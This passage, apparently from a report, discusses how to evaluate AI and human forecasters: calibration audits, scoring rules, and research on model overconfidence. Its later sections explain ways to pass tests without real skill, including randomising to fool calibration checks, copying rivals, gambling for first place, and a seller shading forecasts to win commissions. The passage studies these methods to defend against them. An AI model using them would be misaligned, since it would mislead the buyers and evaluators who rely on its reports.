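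The idea is that a careful forecaster who expects the other group to be careful too can best predict its answer by estimating the truth, so she has to do the same research. Reciprocal scoring therefore exposes people who didn't do the research, misread the question or missed a well-known argument. But it rewards the prevailing view even when that view is wrong. If a colleague has told her that a spray did brilliantly in an unpublished trial, she may think the true chance is 30%, but she will still score better by saying 7% if she expects the other group to say that. The problem is worse with AI systems, because a system can predict a near-copy of itself almost perfectly without knowing anything about colds.

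Peer prediction methods score forecasters by comparing their reports across many questions. Suppose two analysts each label 30 of the manufacturer's 100 suppliers "risky" and the other 70 "safe". If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the suppliers by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, each earns the difference, 22 points. Two lazy analysts who call every supplier "safe" agree 100% of the time, but they would also do so by chance, so they earn nothing.

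This detects reports that contain no information about the particular supplier, but it doesn't show whether the information is any good. If both analysts call a supplier risky whenever its website looks old-fashioned, they will agree as often, and earn as much, as if they had both studied its accounts.

Some versions can reveal knowledge that only a minority has. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give it. Suppose 30% of the forecasters say that a spray trial has failed, but the group as a whole expected, on average, that only 10% would say so. The answer is more popular than predicted, which suggests that those who gave it know something the others don't. But if none of the forecasters know about the failure, no way of scoring their answers will reveal it.

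### Early indicators

Unlike those methods, early indicators use real outcomes. The evaluator looks for events that will resolve in a few years and whose outcomes should change the forecast for the distant event.

For colds, an indicator might be a successful large trial of a broad nasal spray by 2032. Suppose a forecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and puts the chance of such a trial at 80% if they will and 20% if they won't. The overall chance of a successful trial is then 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.2, or about 24%. If the trial succeeds, the forecast for 2040 should rise to 0.056/0.242, or about 23%. If it doesn't, the forecast should fall to about 2%. In 2032 the evaluator can score the 24% like any other forecast and check whether the forecaster changed the 7% as promised.

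The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such indicators for a much larger disagreement. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their views the most.

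Indicators can show that a forecaster was wrong about the first steps towards an outcome, but not that everyone was wrong about how those steps lead to it. For example, a trial may succeed in 2032 and every forecaster may raise the chance to 23% as agreed, but people may still not bother to use a spray twice a day against a mild illness. Each indicator is also only one event, so a forecaster's record means little until it covers dozens of them.

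### What three similar answers about colds establish

The two AI systems and the human forecaster gave the cold question similar chances (7%, 8.8% and 5–10%). Their agreement makes it unlikely that any of them misplaced a decimal point, completely misunderstood the question or based the answer on one odd source. If the second system had given 40%, the reader would have known that at least one answer was badly off.

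The difference between 7% and 8.8% is evidence only about the errors that differ between forecasters, so it doesn't show that the chance is near 7%. Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one they all share, typically four percentage points, and one of their own, typically two points. A single forecast will be off by about √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 points, and the average of three by about √(4² + 2²/3) = 4.2 points. Averaging more forecasts reduces only the part that differs between forecasters.

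The two AI systems could easily make the same errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster is usually a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides its research. Two companies may therefore start from the same model, or from models trained on much the same text, and then find the same web pages. FutureSearch's system based its 7% on the difficulty of blocking over 200 viruses, the time needed for trials and approval, and people's likely reluctance to use the product. These reasons are sensible, and any well-read forecaster would find them first.

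All the models made the same mistake on one FABench question, which asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Every model put the probability between 72% and 99%, with or without search, because industry forecasts were well above that figure. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Someone who had checked one model against another would have felt more confident for no good reason.

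Skilled people make shared mistakes too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of this happening by then. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

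Both mistakes could affect the forecasts on the cold question. FutureSearch calls halving colds an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". The 7% forecast is too low if all three forecasters underestimate how much AI will speed up medicine, and too high if they overestimate how fast a new technology spreads. Their agreement doesn't show whether the forecast is too low or too high.

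### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

A buyer might reasonably ignore all these methods and trust whoever has best forecast the next few months. It is hard to say whether the same forecaster would do well over decades, because so few old long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, looked into historical long-range forecasts and found many too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to score if the agency that measured the relevant figure has stopped measuring it by the deadline.

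The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test the link. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest. Listening only to the best short-range forecasters would therefore not have settled the argument about existential risk, because their opinions covered much the same range as everyone else's.

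Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, so this doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over. The measure of skill was also rough, because with only 38 questions, luck could affect the scores a lot. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a rule that extended existing trends. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

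Tetlock and colleagues have a rarer set of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, that looked up to 25 years ahead and have now resolved. In both years they asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and it fell faster for borders, where specialists had shown no advantage in the short run. That suggests short-range results are a useful guide to longer-range ones, at least within one subject.

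This evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. They had small samples, a crude definition of expertise and a flawed probability scale, and they gave the forecasters little time. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals seldom change, and a method that works for them might fail for technology or consumer demand.

The manufacturer can at least measure how quickly accuracy fades in its own business. It asks the system to forecast late deliveries one week, one month, three months and a year ahead, and calculates the skill score against the dispatcher for each. If skill falls from 30% at one week to 10% at three months and zero at a year, the manufacturer has no reason to pay for the same system's view of which suppliers will survive the next decade. If skill is still 25% at a year, a forecast for two years ahead deserves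 some trust, but one for ten years ahead would still be mostly a guess about whether the pattern continues.

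## Checking the stated confidence of everyday answers by sampling

Most questions people ask an AI system aren't about the future. The manufacturer's staff ask which customs code applies to a bracket, whether a contract lets them reject a late delivery, or which grade of steel meets a standard. The answers are already true or false, so nobody has to wait for an outcome, but a specialist may need half an hour to check one. Checking them all would take too long, and a random sample is enough to estimate how often answers marked "90% sure" are correct.

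### Running an audit

The manufacturer logs every answer with its stated confidence before anyone knows whether it is right. If an answer contains several claims, each needs its own stated confidence, because some may be right and others wrong. At the end of the quarter, a computer draws entries at random, since staff would tend to pick answers that already look odd. Experts then judge the sampled answers without seeing the stated confidence, so that it can't sway them. Finally, the manufacturer compares each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right.

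Suppose the log holds 100,000 answers that the system gave at 90% confidence. The experts check 300 and find 246 right. That is an accuracy of 82%, give or take about 4 points, so the system is overconfident. Roughly 18,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrong, rather than the 10,000 implied by the stated confidence.

The margin of error depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the log, so 300 checks would measure ten million answers about as precisely as 100,000. At an assumed price of $20 per expert check, the audit would cost $6,000, or 6 cents per answer in a log of 100,000. Halving the margin would take 1,200 checks and cost $24,000.

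The manufacturer may do better to spend its money checking the answers where mistakes cost the most. Suppose 5,000 of the answers go straight into customs declarations, where a mistake costs $1,000 instead of the usual $10. A simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 customs answers. If 70% of customs answers are right, 15 checks would measure that share to within about 24 percentage points, and 150 checks would measure it to within about 7.

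So the manufacturer checks 150 customs answers and 150 others, and finds 105 (70%) and 124 (83%) right. Customs answers make up half the sample but only 5% of the log, so it weights each group by its share of the log. This gives 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 83%, which is again about 82%. Adding the groups together without weighting would give 229 out of 300, or 76%. The margin on the overall figure grows from 4 points to 6, but the manufacturer learns that about 1,500 wrong customs answers cost it $1.5 million, while some 16,500 other mistakes cost only $165,000.

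### When the experts are wrong

Experts make mistakes too, and these can make a good system look overconfident. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy, *e* the share of right answers that the experts reject, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The audit will then show an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If *e* and *f* are both 10% and the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the audit shows 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Expert error could therefore explain the whole gap in the example. If the experts err only 5% of the time, an observed 82% implies a true accuracy of about 86%, and with a sample of 300 the manufacturer could no longer be sure that the system was overconfident.

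The manufacturer can estimate these error rates by slipping in some answers that it already knows to be right or wrong. It can also give the same answers to two experts. If each errs 10% of the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on 18% of the answers. But if they make the same mistakes, they will agree, and comparing their judgments won't reveal those mistakes.

Answer keys and automatic markers can also be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions, then reviewed by hand every answer that the automatic marking had rejected. They dropped one disputed question, on the origin of French fries, and found that three of Claude's rejected answers and four of DeepSeek's were right. For example, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for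 the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. In a separate test, an AI marker judged that 20 of 100 biographical claims contradicted Wikipedia, and human review overturned 15 of those judgments.

If a marker wrongly rejects a correct answer that the system gave with 95% confidence, the system looks overconfident. Meyer and colleagues rechecked the rejected answers but not the accepted ones, so their corrections could only make the models look better. An auditor should also recheck some of the accepted answers.

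### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. This works with any system, but the wording of the request affects the result. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right, and the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% mark. If the manufacturer's software sends every answer below 80% to a person, different wording will change which answers that person sees, so the audit has to use the same wording as the software.

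An evaluator can also use the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. One method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the word "True". Another, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is to start the confidence with "0." and read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. If 8 has a probability of 60% and 9 has 40%, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the confidence is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 95% = 89%. Sellers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities, so a buyer may not be able to use either method.

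The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine runs out of ten produce the same customs code, the confidence is 90%. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and the method works only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run.

### How well calibrated recent models are

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the main study, 53 people on a university course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. Ding also ran smaller tests of other methods and of Claude models. The table shows some of Ding's results beside those of Meyer and colleagues, with the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) in percentage points.

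| Questions | Model | Stated number | Token probability of "True" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | DeepSeek Flash | 3 | Not tested | 6 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | Not tested | 14 |
| Graduate science | GPT-4.1 mini | 32 | 39 | 30 |
| Graduate science | GPT-4.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 41 |
| Graduate science | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 35 |

The difficulty of the questions seems to matter more than the method, although the two studies used different models and most of these samples had 100 questions or fewer. The models were right more than 90% of the time on trivia, so high confidence was usually justified. On graduate science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 48% of the time, yet on average 89% of its runs agreed.

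High agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer to a hard question. When at least 80% of a model's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Even on trivia, all three further runs repeated four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight.

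Token probabilities have a different weakness. By the time a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually settled on one, so the words are highly probable whether or not they are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the words in a model's final answer and found a calibration error of 36 points. Those averages still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in that test, so a buyer could correct the numbers and use them. Results from other papers conflict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, and that token probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better than the stated numbers do. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tried a stated number and two measures based on token probabilities,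 and none could pick out the answers that needed a warning.

Larger studies also find that models state too much confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models six sets of questions, including science, law-school logic and reading comprehension. The models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the hard sets and substantially underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern also found in people. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

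The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is widest on the hardest tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, and the company Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to measure their calibration on it. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the company's results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46. This version of the error squares the gaps before averaging, so large ones count for more. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the gap. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

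Models can do much better on questions they have a fair chance of answering. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would have scored 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

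These scores reward knowledge as well as calibration. Suppose two models state 100% for every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.30, although neither model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, therefore compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweight the results so that both have the same accuracy. They found 265 cases in which the model that had looked better calibrated looked worse after the adjustment. Researchers need this adjustment to find out which model's confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones, but a manufacturer deciding whether to act on a "90%" can use the unadjusted gap between stated confidence and accuracy, whatever its cause.

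### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this overconfidence to how the industry grades its models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right raises a model's expected score.

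A model might know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 70 points on average if it guessed, and 60 if it admitted ignorance. A developer choosing between two versions of the model by their test scores would keep the one that guesses. Of ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

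Taking points off for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from giving it. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), the break-even confidence. With *k* = 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and in the example above guessing would cut its score from 60 to 40.

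To set a threshold *t*, a tester can make the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the threshold in their instructions. A tester could then vary the threshold and see whether the model stops answering at the right point, without asking it for probabilities.

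The right penalty depends on the use. If a correct customs answer saves the manufacturer a $20 check and a wrong one costs $1,000, then *k* is 50 and the break-even confidence is 98%, so answers that are right only 70% of the time should all go to a specialist.

At least one prominent test of factual knowledge already penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, publishes the test and deducts one point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that describes it, reports that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of declining. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. By these figures, GPT-5 scores about −10 points per 100 questions and Haiku about −6, so Haiku ranks higher despite knowing less.

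Scores have risen a lot since then. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra has 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly, so it must lose about 24 points through wrong answers and decline only about 9 questions in 100. It still answers about 73% of the time when it doesn't know, so its high score comes much more from knowing the answers than from declining to guess.

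### Training a model to report its confidence

Kalai and colleagues support their diagnosis with theory and a survey of tests. Damani and colleagues tested a similar idea by experiment. Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program usually gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues also made the model state a confidence *q*, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward.

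It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving absurd answers at 0% confidence. Suppose that its answer has a chance *p* of being right. The average reward is *p*, minus the expected Brier score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence *q* equals *p*, its chance of being right. That reward is *p*², so it grows with *p*. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.09. Stating 100% would give −0.40, and a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would give zero. With the log score, stating 30% would give an expected reward of −0.31, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

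Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
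|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Reward including the Brier score | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

On the unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than no training, as we would expect from the argument about guessing. The new reward barely reduced accuracy and roughly halved the calibration error on these tasks. Most of that improvement came from the reward itself, since asking the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty only reduced its error from 46 points to 39.

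The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects, where the error of 21 points was seven times that on the familiar task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern for a different training method. When the evaluators combined stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, the training reduced the error from 17.6 points to 9.7 on familiar tasks and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. A buyer whose questions differ from the seller's training data should therefore run its own audit, even if the seller's published calibration is excellent.

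### Answers that the experts can't settle

An audit needs someone who can find out whether the answers are correct. The manufacturer's experts can look up a customs code, but they may never agree on whether it was a mistake to drop a supplier two years ago. If the auditor leaves out such questions, the published calibration describes only the questions that experts could settle. Scoring them by majority opinion instead would measure how well the system predicts what experts think.

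Mistakes that the experts share with the model are harder to notice. Suppose the model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and the experts approve 90 of them, but ten of those repeat an error in the trade's standard handbook. The audit shows perfect calibration, although the true accuracy is 80%. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to be confident about the handbook's error.

Using a second AI system as a cheap substitute for an expert may make this worse. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 science questions that both got wrong, compared with about five expected by chance. Some of those questions may have had wrong answer keys, but a marker that shared these errors would have approved most of the mistakes.

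Training for calibration has the same limit as auditing, since the reward has to come from an outside source of truth. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration is an exception among its examples because a model can't work out by itself whether its answers are correct.

Nobody can directly measure calibration on questions that nobody can settle, but some experiments come close by asking questions whose answers the tester knows and the model has no way to know. ConfidenceBench includes 50 such "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models mostly stated 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, and were if anything too cautious. That is encouraging, but the kiosk question is obviously one a model can't answer. A question such as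 whether a supplier is hiding a defect gives a model plenty to reason about, and so more opportunity to become overconfident.

Michael and colleagues devised a test in which even the tester doesn't know the individual answer. They told each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared the stated chance with the true frequency for the whole population, taken from official US life tables. The reasoning models had an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models. But on the hardest version, with a margin of one year, all the models averaged 34% confidence when the true chance was about 10%.

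Both tests suggest that a good model can recognise some kinds of uncertainty even when it can't look up the answer. But they don't show that calibration learned on customs codes carries over to disputed judgments. The results on unfamiliar tasks and hard questions suggest that it doesn't, since disputed judgments are likely to be both unfamiliar and hard. Also, every test question in Damani and colleagues' experiment had a known answer.

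The manufacturer could extend the test by paying more to check some difficult answers. Suppose the system often advises on whether a cheaper alloy will survive ten years of vibration. Engineers can't judge whether the advice is right by reading it, but a laboratory can find out for $500 (again an assumed price). Testing 100 answers given at 90% confidence would cost $50,000 and measure the accuracy of such answers to within about 8 points. If about 82% are right, as in the ordinary audit, the manufacturer has some reason to apply the same correction to technical questions it can't afford to test. If only 60% are right, the ordinary audit was a bad guide to the harder questions. In either case, the manufacturer still wouldn't know how to interpret 90% confidence in an answer about whether it should have kept the old supplier, because no laboratory can settle that.

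## How a forecaster can score well without being reliable

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to forecast honestly on each question. But a seller of forecasts also wants to pass the buyer's test, win the contest or please whoever pays it, and an honest forecast isn't always the best way to do that.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Suppose a weather forecaster has no instruments and an enemy controls the rain. If she follows a fixed method, the enemy can work out each forecast in advance. He sends rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so every forecast below 50% is too low and the rest are too high. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that she can still become calibrated if she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

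One method lets a forecaster become well calibrated using only her own record, even if an adversary chooses the weather. She looks for two neighbouring percentages, such as 40% and 41%, where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. She then picks one at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. The adversary must choose the weather before he sees her pick. Whatever he chooses, it improves one percentage's record about as much, on average, as it worsens the other's. Over thousands of days, her calibration error shrinks towards zero. She doesn't need to know any meteorology, but she must learn each day's weather before making the next forecast.

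A forecaster who randomises can also pass Dawid's stricter test, which checks calibration within chosen subsets of days as well as overall. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reports a proof that such a forecaster can, in the long run, pass any list of these checks, even one that includes every rule a computer could use to choose the days.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general result about tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes and end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather does. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities of the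 outcomes. If the opponent had to announce those probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. The minimax theorem, a classic result about two-player games, implies that she can do just as well without hearing them if she randomises her forecasts. Shmaya later extended the result to tests that never have to end.

To prevent this, a tester must ask for more than daily forecasts. *A Nonmanipulable Test*, by Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), constructs a test in which the forecaster must submit a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every possible history of the weather, including histories that never occur. However an ignorant forecaster randomises, she will fail on some sequences of weather. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that those sequences are likely, and they don't recommend the test. Foster and Vohra add that exposing an ignorant forecaster can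 take an extremely long time.

Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate the problem with a contract in which a tester, Alice, pays an expert, Bob, $10,000 for his theory and fines him $100,000 if it fails her test. Suppose a true theory fails 5% of the time. If Bob knows the true theory, he expects to gain $5,000. If he doesn't know it but can manipulate the test, he can expect the same gain, so Alice learns nothing from his willingness to sign. If he neither knows the theory nor can manipulate the test, he will refuse if he assumes the worst, but might still sign if he is optimistic.

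Testing may still be useful to the manufacturer, because the theorems show that an ignorant forecaster has a way to pass, but not that anyone can compute it. Foster and Vohra describe one simple test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem so hard that much commercial encryption relies on it. The theorems also allow for any pattern of weather. A tester who can rule out some patterns in advance may be able to design a test that an ignorant forecaster would fail.

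### What a rival's forecasts reveal

Most buyers compare several forecasters, which makes ignorance much easier to detect. The economists Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a "cross-calibration" test, which checks each forecaster separately on every combination of forecasts. Forecaster A said 30% for all 100 of the manufacturer's shipments, while B said 10% for 60 of them and 60% for the other 40. Only six of those 60 were late, so the test catches A, as does Roth and colleagues' method of checking the cases where two sellers disagree.

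According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass the test in the long run whatever the others do. A rival who doesn't know them will then fail, except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. But if none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, they may all pass. Scoring discrimination also helps, because randomising produces only calibration.

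Comparing forecasters' scores can mislead if one forecaster sees the others' forecasts first. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) studies a simple way to beat a rival by copying. Each time the rival announces a number, the copier checks how often the event has happened after that number so far, and forecasts that frequency. Forecaster C, for instance, said 30% for shipments that were late 10% of the time, and 90% for shipments that were late 60% of the time. A copier who knew nothing about shipping would soon be forecasting about 10% and 60% instead, and would approach a Brier score of 0.15 while C stayed at 0.21. Copying a market price is even simpler. Buyers who want to know which forecasters are knowledgeable should therefore collect all the forecasts before revealing any.

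A well-informed forecaster can also pass a calibration test while holding back much of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that when such an expert maximises its own payoff, its forecasts can be correct on average but less informative than the truth. Suppose B's seller earns a commission on backup orders, which the manufacturer buys whenever the forecast risk exceeds 40%. The seller groups 20 of the 60 low-risk shipments with the 40 high-risk ones and gives every shipment in the group a 43% risk of being late. Without backups, 26 of these 60 shipments would be late, so the forecasts are still calibrated. The manufacturer buys 60 backups instead of 40 and is $30,000 worse off.

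The manufacturer would find nothing wrong with its decisions. If it has only the 43% forecast, spending $120,000 on 60 backups is better than losing $130,000 on 26 late shipments. Foster and Hart prove more generally that someone who takes calibrated forecasts at face value could not have done better with any other fixed response to the same numbers. But a better-informed forecast would have saved money, and the Brier score reflects this, worsening from 0.15 to 0.18. The manufacturer could notice the change by comparing the system with an honest rival or with the system's earlier record.

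### Gambling for first place

Paleka and colleagues describe a contest in which forecasters in September 2024 predict political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both results and averages them, but a forecaster who only wants to come first can do better by assuming one candidate will win.

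Suppose a Republican and a Democrat are equally likely to win an election, and 100 questions depend on the result. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving "yes" if the Republican wins and a 20% chance if the Democrat wins.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score if the Republican wins | Brier score if the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

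The gambler's forecasts are much worse on average. But if he competes with nine honest forecasters of equal skill, he comes first about half the time, while each of the others does so about 6% of the time. With a single prize of $10,000, gambling wins about $5,000 on average, compared with about $560 for honest forecasting. The gambler is no worse off finishing last than second, because only first place wins money. If another gambler bets on the Democrat, the honest forecasters will hardly ever win.

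The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning, taking into account how many competitors had made similar predictions. It is unclear whether AI systems deliberately gamble in this way, since current models may not be consistent enough to do it. But a similar result can happen by accident. If an evaluator tests many systems with different political leanings, the one whose leaning happened to match the election result may score highest, and a buyer who picks it will probably be disappointed next time.

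A buyer can look for such a bet before the election by asking the forecaster how likely each party is to win and how likely each event is under either result. If the forecaster gives each party a 50% chance, and gives an event an 80% chance under one result and 20% under the other, its overall forecast for that event should be 50%. An overall forecast of 80% would contradict its other answers. A more careful forecaster will avoid the contradiction by claiming to be 99% sure who will win, but that makes the bet visible.

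Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election affects more than one. If the gambler makes a similar bet in each of three periods, he has to win all three to beat the honest forecasters' average, so his chance falls from 50% to 12.5%. Over ten periods it is about 5%. They also suggest borrowing the methods financial analysts use to adjust an investor's returns for risk.

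Organisers can also change the prize rule. The simplest change is to pay everyone in proportion to their scores, but this spreads the money thinly. A lottery keeps a single prize. With *n* entrants, it gives each of them a chance of winning equal to

(1/*n*) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − the entrant's own Brier score).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 100%. An entrant's chance rises in direct proportion to the improvement in their score, so they do best by forecasting honestly, which gives them the best expected score. In the contest above, the gambler would have a 10.9% chance of winning the prize after a Republican victory and a 7.3% chance after a Democratic one. The average is 9.1%, less than the 10% he would have had with an honest forecast.

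This fairness means that the prize often goes to a mediocre forecaster. In a contest of ten, someone who scored 0.15 while everyone else scored 0.25 would have only an 11% chance of winning. Organisers can favour skill more strongly by holding a separate draw for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws. But honesty is then guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the questions are independent, and here all 100 depend on one election.

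### Selective records

Suppose a buyer uses a test of skill that an unskilled forecaster has a 5% chance of passing. If 100 unskilled forecasters take it, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The 100 forecasters might be rival companies, or versions of one company's system, of which the company advertises only the best.

If each of them has a true Brier score of 0.25 and answers 100 questions, the luckiest will score around 0.21, an apparent skill of about 15% over always saying 50%. This assumes that their luck is independent and varies as much as in the earlier comparison of two systems (a standard deviation of 0.15 per question).

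A buyer who knows that there were 100 entries can correct for this by lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.05%. The chance that at least one unskilled entrant passes is then about 5%, but detecting real skill takes nearly three times as many questions. Alternatively, the buyer can retest the five winners on new questions. If none has any skill, the chance that at least one passes again is only 23%. A buyer who sees one advertised result and doesn't know how many others the seller discarded can only retest.

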